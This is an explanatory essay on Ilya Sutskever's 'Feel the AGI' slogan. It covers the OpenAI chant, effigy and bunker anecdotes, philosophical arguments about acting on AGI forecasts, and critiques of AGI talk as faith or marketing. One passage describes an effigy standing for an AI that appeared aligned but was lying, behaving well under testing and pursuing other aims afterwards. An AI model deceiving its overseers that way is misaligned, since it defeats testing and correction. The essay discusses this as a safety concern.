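# "Feel the AGI": Ilya Sutskever's Rallying Cry at OpenAI and the Dispute over What It Did

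## The chant at OpenAI and how it was reported

"Feel the AGI" is a slogan of Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded the AI company OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do most mental work at least as well as a person. To "feel" it is to believe at a gut level, not just intellectually, that such a machine is coming soon. The wider public learned of the slogan in November 2023, when Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that Sutskever had led employees in chanting it at OpenAI's 2022 holiday party, at the California Academy of Sciences in San Francisco.

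People in and around the field have since adopted the phrase, some sincerely and some mockingly. Those who use it sincerely think that people who merely agree that AGI is near often keep acting as though it were not. To critics, it sounds like a religious congregation, a sales pitch, or colleagues talking each other into something. Both groups cite the same few scenes at OpenAI, though the accounts of those scenes come from fewer witnesses than their fame would suggest.

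### The words and the company

OpenAI's charter, its statement of founding principles, describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Other people set the bar for AGI at matching humans. Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than people at nearly every cognitive task. According to Fortune (2023), Sutskever held that AGI would only match humans, while superintelligence would surpass them and could arrive within ten years.

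Hao, who covered OpenAI from early on, recalls in Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI* a joke from that time that every employee you asked would define AGI differently. The employees who chanted "Feel the AGI" together may therefore not all have had the same thing in mind.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. A system that does not is called unaligned. This is mostly a nuisance in a chatbot but could be catastrophic in a superintelligence, because the makers might have no way to correct a machine that is smarter than they are.

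OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit, and its purposes included safety and counterbalancing the AI labs of large firms such as Google. Four years later it created a "capped-profit" company, which limits what investors can earn, and took $1 billion from Microsoft. At the end of November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which gained 100 million users in under two months.

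Sutskever had a lot of standing at OpenAI. As a student of Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, he had helped build AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that persuaded much of the field to take neural networks seriously. He came to OpenAI from Google, and he gets much of the credit for its bet that larger networks, trained on more data, would keep getting better. He also sat on the board, and from July 2023 he and Jan Leike led the Superalignment team, which was meant to work out how to align a superintelligence. When he told people to "feel the AGI", his bet on larger networks had just succeeded publicly, which gave his words more weight than those of an ordinary enthusiast.

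### What *The Atlantic* reported

*Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, by Hao and Warzel, came out within days of the board's vote, which Sutskever joined, to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the article is about the strain that ChatGPT's success put on the company, but people remember a short passage about Sutskever. Three employees who had worked with him told the reporters that he had begun to behave like a spiritual leader. His constant refrain was "Feel the AGI". Besides the chant at the party, there was a reaction emoji of the phrase, which employees had made for Slack, the company's messaging system.

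The same article reported that Sutskever had burned an effigy, and Business Insider's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever once burned a wooden effigy to show his commitment* (2023) relayed the details the next day. Sutskever had commissioned the wooden effigy from a local artist to represent an "unaligned" AI, and he burned it at a leadership offsite earlier in 2023 to symbolize OpenAI's dedication to building AI in humanity's interest. The account came from two people "familiar with the event", a phrase journalists use for both witnesses and people who heard about an event secondhand.

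The article cited three anonymous sources for the comparison with a spiritual leader and two for the effigy. It gave no separate count of witnesses for the chant. However, a large part of the staff could have contradicted an invented story about a holiday party, and none of the later reports discussed here includes a denial.

### The effigy again, and the bunker

Hao was already working on a book about OpenAI when the article appeared. Willison (2023), a short post by the programmer Simon Willison that recommends the article and shares its title, *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, says that Hao's research for the book informed the reporting. *Empire of AI*, published in May 2025, told some of the same stories at greater length. It is not independent confirmation of the article, because it is the work of the same reporter with more material.

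In the book, by contrast, Sutskever tells the assembled scientists that the effigy stands for an AGI that OpenAI had built and believed to be good and aligned, but then found to be lying. He says the company has a duty to destroy it, and sets it alight.

The two versions are compatible, since a deceitful AI is one kind of unaligned AI, but they give the burning different meanings. In the 2023 article, the figure stands for bad AI in general, which everyone opposes, so burning it commits nobody to anything. In the book, it stands for a specific worry in alignment research, that a system might behave well while people are testing it and pursue something else afterwards. Burning that figure also meant asking the company's leaders to picture themselves scrapping their own greatest success when they would least want to. If the book is right, the scene was closer to a rehearsal for that decision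 than to a ceremonial burning, which readers could not have guessed from the 2023 article alone.

Hao also describes a meeting in the summer of 2023 between Sutskever and a group of new researchers. *The Atlantic* excerpted this part, and Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* reproduces long passages of it. Sutskever was laying out a plan and began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker". A researcher interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," Sutskever answered. He said the core scientists would need protection because governments everywhere would want a technology that powerful, and added that going into the bunker would be optional.

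The researcher who told Hao about this also offered an interpretation, describing a group of people, Sutskever among them, "who believe that building AGI will bring about a rapture". The researcher added for emphasis, "Literally, a rapture." Many American evangelicals believe that in the rapture Christ will take the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. Nothing in the passage shows Sutskever using the word himself, and the researcher was describing other people's beliefs. Hao uses such remarks to support a larger thesis that belief in AGI is quasi-religious, but this one is testimony about how Sutskever came across to a colleague.

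The excerpt also contains better-supported claims. Hinton, speaking under his own name, is one of two sources for the statement that Sutskever had come to think AGI was imminent. Hao writes that by that summer Sutskever was spending half his time on safety, after years of spending most of it on making the systems more capable. To people around him, he seemed both more excited and more afraid than ever.

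### How the story changed in the retelling

Accounts of the chant disagree about where it happened. Hao and Warzel place it at one party. In a 2025 essay for *MIT Technology Review* that Mind Matters quotes, Will Douglas Heaven writes that Sutskever "is said to have led chants" at team meetings, but he names no witness. Other accounts place it at a company retreat or around the office.

Some of this is probably innocent confusion. If the phrase was a constant refrain, people did hear it in meetings and around the office, and a writer working from memory could easily confuse that with the chant. The retreat may have come from the effigy story. Still, the changes all make the events seem more ritualistic. One chant at a party shortly after the company had released its first great hit sounds like high spirits, but the retellings turn it into regular chanting at team meetings, which sounds like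 liturgy. Within days there were also retellings in which Sutskever liked to burn effigies, though the reporters had described only one.

The bunker story changed more as it was retold. In Hao's text, one researcher who was present recounts the exchange, and two other sources confirm that Sutskever commonly mentioned such a bunker. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI's Top Scientist Wanted to "Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI"*, writes that two other people present confirmed the exchange itself. This makes the single conversation look better attested than it is and omits the more interesting fact that Sutskever kept bringing the subject up. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, attribute the words to "people present at the time", although Hao cites only one person who was there.

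"Doomsday" is also an addition. In Hao's passage, the purpose is only to keep a few valuable scientists safe while governments scrambled for what they had made. That may be a grandiose thing to expect, but it doesn't require expecting the end of the world, and governments have guarded weapons scientists before.

Al-Sibai's retelling also adds a small detail that bears directly on whether Sutskever was sincere. Hao wrote only that he "replied", while Al-Sibai wrote that he spoke "matter-of-factly". Hao's wording leaves open whether he was serious, smiling, or joking with a straight face. Al-Sibai's article also says Sutskever claimed in 2022 that some AI models are "slightly conscious", but he had posted only that today's large neural networks *may be* slightly conscious.

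### How much the evidence will bear

The anonymous testimony comes from three employees on Sutskever's manner, two people on the effigy, and three on the bunker, which is between three and eight people in total, depending on how much the groups overlap. Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former employees for the book. That is good reason to trust its general picture of the company, but it does not mean that all of them saw the fire.

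The timing of the first report is another reason for some caution. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff were fighting over Altman's removal, and Sutskever was the best-known person on the losing side. A source might have told the same anecdotes to make him look unhinged, or to make him look like the one executive who took the danger seriously. Such motives may help explain why these particular details reached a reporter that week, though they are not evidence that anyone made anything up.

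Sutskever does not confirm the scenes or explain what he meant by them in any of these reports. Business Insider asked OpenAI for comment outside US working hours and got no immediate answer. Hetzner and Ivanova also contacted both OpenAI and Sutskever outside working hours, in 2025. The lack of a response in these circumstances is neither an admission nor a denial.

Sutskever very likely used the phrase all the time and led a chant of it at least once. He likely burnt an effigy in front of senior colleagues, though what it stood for is less certain. He also likely talked about a bunker more than once, but the exact wording of the bunker exchange depends on one person's memory.

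### Joke or ritual

As soon as the first stories appeared, some readers said that all of this was workplace humour that outsiders had misunderstood. Burning Man, the yearly festival in the Nevada desert, ends with the burning of a huge wooden figure, and it has been popular with Bay Area technology workers for decades. People who go there would recognise commissioning a wooden man from a local artist and burning him at an offsite as a bit of fun. Many companies have odd rituals, such as sales teams ringing bells or software engineers writing the flaws in their code on slips of paper and burning them. The emoji fits this reading, because people do not usually make emoji of things they hold sacred. So does the line about the bunker being optional, which sounds like a deadpan joke.

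This reading explains the form of the scenes better than the religious one does, and it needs no special theory of what was wrong with the people at OpenAI. It explains the scenes' content less well. A sales team's bell signals only that someone made a sale, whereas Sutskever used the effigy to deliver a message, quite an exacting one in Hao's fuller version, to the people who would have to act on it. He also gave a reason for the bunker and brought it up again with different listeners. The bunker may have been a running joke, but it concerned an event that he told the press could be followed by superintelligence within the decade, and he had moved half his working time to preparing for it.

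The chant may have been both joking and sincere. In 2019 Sutskever officiated at the wedding of his co-founder Greg Brockman in OpenAI's offices, with a robotic hand as the ring bearer. The wedding was real, even though the robotic hand was a joke. People who are close to each other and a little embarrassed by solemnity often joke on serious occasions, and outsiders who hear about it second-hand tend to report only the joke or only the solemnity.

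The reports indicate that Sutskever believed what the slogan says, as far as anyone can tell from outside. Hinton says so, naming him, and Sutskever said similar things to strangers. At a reception for visiting academics and artists in the company's San Francisco offices, he told the guests that creating AGI was the most profound thing that can be done.

Much less is known about the employees who chanted along, and people can join a chant their chief scientist starts at a party without any conviction. The closest thing to named testimony comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who worked on safety at OpenAI under Sutskever and Leike. In *Openness on OpenAI*, he calls the colleagues he met "dead serious" about getting AI right for humankind, and adds that he mostly met the ones who cared about safety. He was writing about the mission, not the chant, and a person could be dead serious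 about the mission and still find the chant very funny.

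## The case for feeling that AGI is near

Jan Leike used the phrase "feel the AGI" when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, the same week as Sutskever, with whom he had led the Superalignment team. Near the end of a thread on X giving his reasons, he told OpenAI's staff, "Learn to feel the AGI." They worked towards AGI every day, and most of them presumably accepted that it was coming, but Leike thought they had not taken it in.

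People who use the phrase sincerely now usually mean something like coming to feel and act on a belief that one already accepts intellectually, which could also be called emotional internalization.

### Leike's resignation thread

Leike wrote that leaving was one of the hardest things he had ever done, because people urgently needed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. He had joined OpenAI because he thought it was the best place in the world to do that. But he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities, until they reached a breaking point. He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, alignment and the effects on society.

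Leike also complained about compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Safety researchers need it for their experiments and have to compete for it with the rest of the company. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough, and that its research was getting harder and harder to do. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) takes its headline from his best-known line, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

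Leike ended by asking the staff to act with the gravitas their work called for. He said he believed they could "ship" (software companies' term for "release") the cultural change that OpenAI needed.

In this thread, Leike uses the phrase to demand caution and some fairly specific sacrifices. A company that felt the AGI in his sense would give its safety researchers more chips and delay some products. He had lost the dispute he was describing, so his account of who neglected what is one side of the story, but what he meant by the phrase is clear. Sutskever, whose slogan it was, took a very different tone in his own farewell that week. Goldman and Kahn quote him as "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial".

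People outside the AI companies have since used the phrase in earnest too. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for *The New York Times*, did so in a March 2025 column, which the Oman Observer also ran as *AI will soon be smarter than humans*. The column opens with eight statements beginning "I believe", the last of which is that the right time to start preparing for AGI is now. Roose reported that people in San Francisco talked about "feeling the AGI". He used to scoff at the idea, but changed his mind because the people building the systems were alarmed and the systems kept getting better. The phrase was still in use in February 2026, when *The Atlantic* published *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* (Wong, 2026).

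### Sutskever's own account

In November 2025, when he was running a new company, Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that "it's very hard to feel the AGI". He compared it to talking about what it is like to be old and frail. You can have the conversation and try to imagine it, but then you "come back to reality where that's not the case". He thought most people who work on AI can't imagine AGI either, because it is too different from what they see every day.

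This is odd coming from someone who had led a room in chanting the phrase three years earlier. He no longer seemed to think that urging people to feel the AGI would work. "You've got to be showing the thing," he said. He said the aim should be to "communicate the AI, not the idea". Earlier in the interview he had contrasted reading an essay about what AI will do, which leaves you thinking it was an interesting essay, with watching an AI do it.

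He had given similar advice that June, when the University of Toronto awarded him an honorary degree. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life* quotes him arguing in his speech that the brain is a biological computer and asking why a digital one couldn't do the same things. But according to the summary by Shimabukuro (2025), his main message was that the best way to prepare for AI is to experience it first-hand. Someone can quickly accept the argument about the brain without changing any plans.

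Safe Superintelligence had planned to build superintelligence before releasing any products. After changing his mind, Sutskever told Patel that he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually, which might alter the company's plans. Nobody can show people AGI before building it, so showing them today's AI helps only if it gives them roughly the right impression of stronger systems. Showing people AI also means releasing products, and the product that makes the public aware of AI's power may be one of the shiny ones that Leike complained about.

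### The argument in steps

Leike and Sutskever were not writing philosophy, but the reasoning behind their remarks goes something like this:

1. Many people who build AI accept that AGI may come soon and could be dangerous.
2. They act much as they would if they did not accept it.
3. A vivid sense that it is coming would bring their conduct into line with what they accept.
4. So they should cultivate that sense.

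The conclusion also depends on the belief being roughly correct, because acting wholeheartedly on a false belief is usually worse than acting on it half-heartedly.

Nobody cited here has measured how common the gap in step 2 is, so the evidence is testimony. Some of the most candid comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Carlsmith laughed when he first heard of the danger from AI, in 2013. He came to take the argument seriously and later worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which studied such risks, but the danger still didn't feel real to him. When he thought of nuclear war he imagined charred cities, but when he thought of AI he had hardly any picture at all. He once asked someone at the office how to imagine an AI killing people, and the answer was "whirling knives". He met some people who were viscerally frightened, and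 many others who agreed with the argument but still had a gut feeling that life would stay normal.

An idea from the philosophy of mind may explain how people get into this state. In *Alief and Belief*, Tamar Szabó Gendler (2007) describes visitors to the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway some 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. They step onto it because they believe it will hold, yet some are terrified. Gendler says that they *alieve* they are in danger. An alief is a bundle of associations (how a situation looks, how it feels, what the body gets ready to do) that the surroundings can set off regardless of what the person believes. She argues that the visitors aren't pretending, fooling themselves, forgetting that the glass is solid, or hedging against a small chance that it will break. She thinks she would cross such a bridge if her child were in trouble on the other side, but would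 still shudder.

Gendler does not discuss AI, but Carlsmith's colleagues seem to be the reverse of the Skywalk visitor, who feels in danger though she believes she is safe. They believed they were in danger but felt safe. If so, giving them another argument would be pointless, since they already accept the conclusion. Gendler thinks aliefs can change through habit, as new associations replace old ones, and that people can also induce them on purpose. For example, she sets her watch five minutes fast, and seeing it makes her hurry even though she knows it is wrong. On this view, "Feel the AGI" would work something like the watch, as a deliberate way to induce an alief.

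Not every philosopher thinks the concept of alief is necessary. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's cases. Albahari (2014), in *Alief or belief?*, asks whether we should judge what people believe by what they sincerely endorse or by what they do and feel. Ordinary beliefs and desires may also explain why a researcher says AGI is five years away and carries on as usual. She may think nothing she does will affect the outcome, or she may like her job. She may not really believe the five-year estimate and repeat it because everyone around her does. More feeling would not obviously help in any of these cases, and in the last one she would be working up an emotion about something she doesn't believe.

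### The arithmetic of waiting

Another of Carlsmith's arguments doesn't depend on any theory of gut feelings. If you reason well, and expect to keep doing so, your credence now (your degree of confidence, expressed as a probability) should equal the average of the credences you might have later, weighted by how likely you are to end up with each.

Suppose you think that seeing the next few generations of AI will leave you either 50% confident that AGI is near or 10% confident, with an even chance of each. Then your credence today should be:

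0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%

If you think you are as likely as not to see the machine, it is a mistake to say 10% today and wait until you see it to revise that estimate.

Carlsmith's own example concerns "doom", meaning an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, and GPT-6, which was hypothetical when he wrote. In it, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put the probability of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate now should be 42%. They can consistently predict that it will probably rise, because an 80% chance of an 8-point rise balances a 20% chance of a 32-point fall.

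The trouble starts when the scary machine is too far away to scare you. Asked today, you guess that you would put doom at only 20% if GPT-6 were scary smart, which brings your overall figure down to 18%. Then you meet the thing and jump to 50%. Carlsmith shows how someone could profit from this. Today you would agree to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom, with the sale to go through only if GPT-6 turns out scary smart. You expect the ticket to be worth $20 to you by then. When the day comes you value it at $50 and have to hand it over for $30. (How anyone would collect on the ticket is another matter.)

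There is also a limit on how much more worried you can expect to become. The chance of your credence growing tenfold should be at most one in ten. If your credence is 5% now, a one-in-ten chance of it reaching 50% already accounts for the full 5%.

Carlsmith had made a mistake of this sort himself. In a 2021 report he had put the probability of doom by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply about an 8% chance of doom if such AI exists. He was in effect predicting that he would look at machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, and feel 92% sure that they wouldn't cause doom. He didn't expect to feel that confident, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

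Some increase in worry is legitimate. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are drifting down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a one-in-ten chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If you reach the spot where a sign would have told you there was no waterfall, and there is no sign, the risk rises to 10%. Someone who thinks AGI is likely but probably safe should likewise expect to get a little more nervous as it approaches. A jump to 50% would be justified only if they had learned something surprising about the waterfall, or if the earlier figure was wrong.

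A sceptic can accept this arithmetic and remain a sceptic, though. Suppose you see only a 5% chance of ever meeting a machine that would raise your credence to 50%, and otherwise expect to settle at 1%. Your credence now should be about 3.5%. The argument has force for people who already expect AI to get much better and treat that as a reason to worry later.

### What a feeling adds to a number

People can express how strongly they believe something as a percentage, but feelings mostly don't work that way, and nobody knows what it would be like to feel the AGI at 30%. Someone whose evidence supports a 30% chance, and who works at the feeling until AGI seems certain, has replaced their earlier error with overconfidence.

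Carlsmith knows that gut feelings can overreact. He gives the example of a person with a phobia of flying who knows that a crash will seem much more likely once she is on the plane. She should not raise her estimate now to match. He trusts his own future fear of AI more than hers because his future self will have seen more, whereas the passenger learns nothing new about planes by sitting in one. But this defence covers only fear that comes from seeing the AI itself. Fear that somebody stirs up beforehand, at a party for instance, is based on no more information than the passenger's.

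One way to test a method of producing the feeling is to ask whether it would work equally well if AGI were a century away. Chanting would, so the feeling it produces is no evidence that AGI is near, just as Gendler's fast watch is no evidence that she is late. Trying out a new model is different, because a bad model would disappoint the user instead of producing the feeling. By this test, Sutskever's 2025 advice is an improvement on his 2022 practice.

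A defender of the chant could argue that it was meant as a reminder, not as proof. Carlsmith mentions the practice of putting ashes on one's forehead to remember that one will die, and writes that "Realization is an art distinct from belief." This is a good defense of the ashes, because death is certain and people only need to keep it in mind. But people in the field still disagree about when AGI will arrive, and a reminder of something that may be false can do harm.

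It is also unclear how much a phrase can affect people by itself. Gendler relied on experiments by the psychologist John Bargh, in which people who had unscrambled sentences containing words like "wrinkle" and "bingo" walked more slowly to the lift. She considered the general phenomenon established beyond reasonable doubt. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues tried to reproduce the slow walking in 2012 and mostly failed, and many psychologists have since lost confidence in such results.

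People with an accurate forecast of AGI may not also need to feel that it is near. Much of what Leike asked for was a matter of budgets and schedules, and a company can reserve computing power for safety research whether or not anyone has the feeling. One reply is that people who feel nothing don't vote for such budgets. Sutskever told Patel that he remembered reading about a man who had lost his emotions through brain damage. The man was articulate and did fine on tests, but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever was making a point about how to train AI, not defending the slogan. The case suggests that people decide badly with no emotion, but it doesn't show that more emotion would help. Sutskever also said that hunger misleads people who live surrounded by food.

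Even a well-founded feeling that AGI is near doesn't determine how people respond to it. Leike wanted it to make them careful, but it might equally make them want to build AGI first. It can also make them miserable. Carlsmith warns that making doom vivid isn't always productive, and regards staying motivated and undepressed as a separate art.

### Ignoring good arguments on purpose

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, thinks that the gap between accepting a claim and acting on it, which has so far looked like a defect, is a safeguard for most people. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, as did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth when he read other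 cranks, who were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky and contradicted one another. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history. If a false argument would sound just as convincing as a true one, he argues, then its persuasiveness is no evidence that it is true, and you should keep the opinion you started with.

Alexander suspects that most people have learned from bad experiences to be wary of arguments, and that they are usually being sensible when they nod at one and then do nothing about it. He thinks people should learn to take ideas seriously only after they have every skill that helps them tell which ideas are correct. His example is the terrorist with an engineering degree, who may never have lost an argument badly enough to become wary. To someone with this view, "Feel the AGI" looks like an attempt to switch off a useful caution. Carlsmith partly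 agrees, saying that people who want you to ignore your gut are sometimes trying to get past important defences.

The best reply starts from limits that Alexander places on his own argument. He trusts his own reasoning in most matters, and suspends it mainly for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He is also glad that some people never learn the helplessness, because only they can notice when something everyone takes for granted is wrong. Leike and Sutskever were talking to AI researchers. Knowing how to build a neural network is not the same as knowing when AGI will arrive, but these researchers knew much more about AI than Alexander knew about the Bronze Age.

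The case for AGI now rests on results as well as argument. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) recounts how, in ten days of November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, as well as a run of other results. A proof checker rejects a false proof, however persuasive it is. People still set the agenda for that work, according to VentureBeat, so the systems did not yet do everything. But anyone deciding whether to take AGI seriously now has much more evidence to look at than people at the 2022 party had.

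Looking at what AI can do may not be enough to make someone feel that AGI is near. Carlsmith noticed that when AI does something he had expected to find frightening, he is still in the same apartment, wearing the same socks, so he concludes that this can't be the frightening thing. Sutskever also told Patel that people get used to things pretty fast.

Roose offers a way to act without first feeling that AGI is near. He admits that his forecast could be off by ten years, but argues that most of the recommended preparations, such as modernizing the energy grid, hardening cybersecurity and teaching AI literacy in schools, are worth making anyway. This answers Alexander's worry quite well, because nobody ruins their life by supporting better cybersecurity, even if a bad argument persuaded them to. But these measures require little, and a person could support all of them without feeling anything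 about AGI. Leike was asking a company to hold back products it could sell because of a danger it couldn't yet point to, and few people will do that for an argument they accept but don't feel.

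## The charges of religious conviction and hype

People who try to feel that AGI is near may become more realistic, as Leike hoped, or just more credulous. Critics of the slogan expect the latter, and they make two different charges. The first is that belief in AGI works like a religious faith, which would make the believers sincere but their forecasts unreliable. The second is that talk of AGI is a sales pitch, which can succeed whether or not the speaker believes it.

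Hao makes both accusations. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, an interviewer asks her whether Altman has lied about OpenAI's abilities or fallen for his own marketing, and she answers that it is really hard to work out whether he is a believer or just finds other people's belief politically useful.

### Belief in AGI as a faith

Hao argues that "quasi-religious movements" have grown up in Silicon Valley around two ideas, that AGI could solve all of humanity's problems and that it could kill everyone. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the "Quasi-Religious" Push*, she calls the two camps boomers and doomers. They disagree about how fast to build and release AI, but both think AGI is possible and coming soon, and both conclude that they need to be the ones who control it.

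She calls this religious because, she argues, there is no scientific evidence that anyone can build AGI, so a strong conviction that it will happen soon can rest only on belief. The chants and burning effigies have little to do with it. She also asked people in both camps to explain exactly how we would get to utopia or the apocalypse, and says they couldn't. One boomer, a researcher, told her that after AGI "everything becomes perfect". She asked how it would feed people who have no food. He wasn't sure, but thought it could help the middle class. When she pressed him, he suggested cash payouts from the trillions of dollars that AGI would create, and she asked which institutions would pay them.

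It's a good question, and someone who hasn't thought about it shouldn't promise paradise. But it concerns what happens after AGI arrives, so the researcher could be right about the date even with a poor grasp of welfare policy.

The doomers, as Hao describes them, had something closer to an argument. They think human intelligence is entirely computation, so enough data and computing power will eventually recreate it. Digital minds could then share what they learn perfectly, whereas people miscommunicate all the time, so they would soon outstrip us and might decide to get rid of us. Any of these premises could be wrong, and "eventually" could be a very long time, but a sceptic can at least dispute them. The first premise, which Sutskever's speech in Toronto also relied on, is much older than OpenAI. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, described human beings as "very complicated machines"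 in 1956. Hanna and Bender (2025) quote him in *The Myth of AGI*, though they see mysticism about a "robot god" in the whole business.

In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Will Douglas Heaven (2025), a journalist who had reported on AI for more than a decade, compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. He points to predictions flexible enough to survive failure, a hidden truth for believers to uncover, a hope of salvation, and a division between insiders who get it and outsiders who don't. *Are you feeling it?*, a copy of the essay posted by leaf.dance, quotes Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh. She says people are used to hearing that a technology is the future, as they did with computers and then the internet, but that this case is different because "AGI doesn't exist".

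Some of these features are less damning than they sound. Nuclear fusion researchers have been pushing back their dates for decades, and nobody calls fusion a conspiracy theory. Insiders who think they know something outsiders don't may also be right. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022, though OpenAI didn't release it until the following March. He remembers the first week with it as "just feeling the reality of it", after years of dreaming about AGI. So when Sutskever led the chant at the 2022 holiday party, OpenAI had had GPT-4 for about four months. Some of what looked like faith to outsiders may have been a reaction to evidence they hadn't seen.

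Insiders also misjudged things badly in the same months. Brockman says that whenever OpenAI has a new model, its staff see only flaws in the previous one. OpenAI had to pay about 200 people to test ChatGPT before its release, and he didn't expect it to take off as it did. People who had seen GPT-4 knew more about it than the public did, but that didn't make them experts on when AGI would arrive, or even on what the public would want a month later.

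The AI researcher David Krueger replied that the real article of faith is the denial of AGI. His reply applies to people who are certain that machines can never match humans, since they also have to believe something unproven about what brains can do, but not to people who think AGI is possible and see no good reason to expect it soon. Hao's own position is somewhere between the two. She told Scientific American that there is no scientific consensus on what intelligence is, which is a reason to doubt forecasts in both directions, but then made a forecast herself by calling AGI "a tiny possibility on the far-off horizon".

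### What talk of AGI brings in

The commercial charge could be true even if nobody was deluded. According to Hao, Altman started late, when Google already employed much of the best AI talent, and he couldn't compete with Google on money. He offered a non-profit with a mission instead, to attract researchers and public goodwill. Hao opens her book with a line that Altman quoted on his blog in 2013, two years before he co-founded OpenAI, which says that successful people build companies and the most successful build religions. Altman added that the best way to build a religion seemed to be to build a company.

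"AGI" was at first an odd choice for marketing. Hao says that scientists looked down on the term at the time, so OpenAI recruited a small group of people who already believed in it. The term may have put off some applicants, but a staff of people who were already convinced would explain much of the fervour at the company, even without Sutskever's influence.

The word was more useful for raising money. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues in *The AGI Mythology* that the promise of AGI keeps investment flowing into computing infrastructure. The companies say that more data and computing power will produce better AI, and that the best AI will be worth almost anything. An investor who accepts this should fund whichever company can build the biggest data centres. Because nobody has agreed on what AGI is, there is also no point at which the companies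 have to stop building. Sutskever has benefited too. AI Now cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from March 2025 that his new company was already worth $30 billion. It had no product, so investors were paying for its team and its prospects.

The prospect of AGI also helps companies politically. If AGI is about to change everything, government plans for present-day AI can seem beside the point. The prospect can also excuse harm that AI does now. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, has argued that we shouldn't worry about the emissions of data centres, because AGI will solve climate change. AI Now objects that earlier promises of a technical fix at least had to explain how the fix would work. It also complains that AGI talk turns people who build AI into authorities on everything AI might affect, so that nurses and teachers become bystanders to changes in their own jobs.

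Critics most often cite Stargate as an example. Altman announced the $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure at the White House in January 2025 with the investor Masayoshi Son and others. Altman said there that the project would let AGI "get built here". Son said AGI was coming "very, very soon" but wasn't the goal, because superintelligence would come after it. Hao points out that the money was private, even though the president was at the announcement.

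AI Now calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Hanna and Bender think promises of AGI motivated Stargate and helped a ten-year ban on state AI laws pass the House of Representatives. But the argument failed in the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban about a month after their article appeared.

These incentives are a reason to discount what the companies say, but not to assume it is false. Drug companies, for example, profit from selling antibiotics that work. AI Now argues that warnings about extinction also boost the industry by making AI look all-powerful. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the people giving the warnings are insincere. Counting both promises and warnings as hype would also make the critics' theory as flexible as the predictions Heaven complains about.

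### The phrase as advertising

Altman used the phrase to promote GPT-4.5 on X in February 2025, writing that trying the model had been more of a "feel the AGI" moment for testers than he had expected. Leike had earlier used it to ask for caution.

A year later, in February 2026, Altman said that OpenAI had basically built AGI, and explained that this was a "spiritual statement". By the summer he apparently thought AGI was still to come. *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, 龙's Chinese account of a podcast interview with him, reports his view that AGI is very close and that GPT-5.6 is almost at the threshold.

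OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Brockman ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes more of the briefing from The New Stack, a technology news site. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun. When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

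The contract was with Microsoft. In a leaked agreement, the two companies had defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit, which is an odd definition of intelligence but one that can be checked. While the contract depended on AGI, claiming that it had arrived could have had legal consequences. By September 2026 the claim had no such consequences, and it made a good headline. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that Brockman might as well use it as one.

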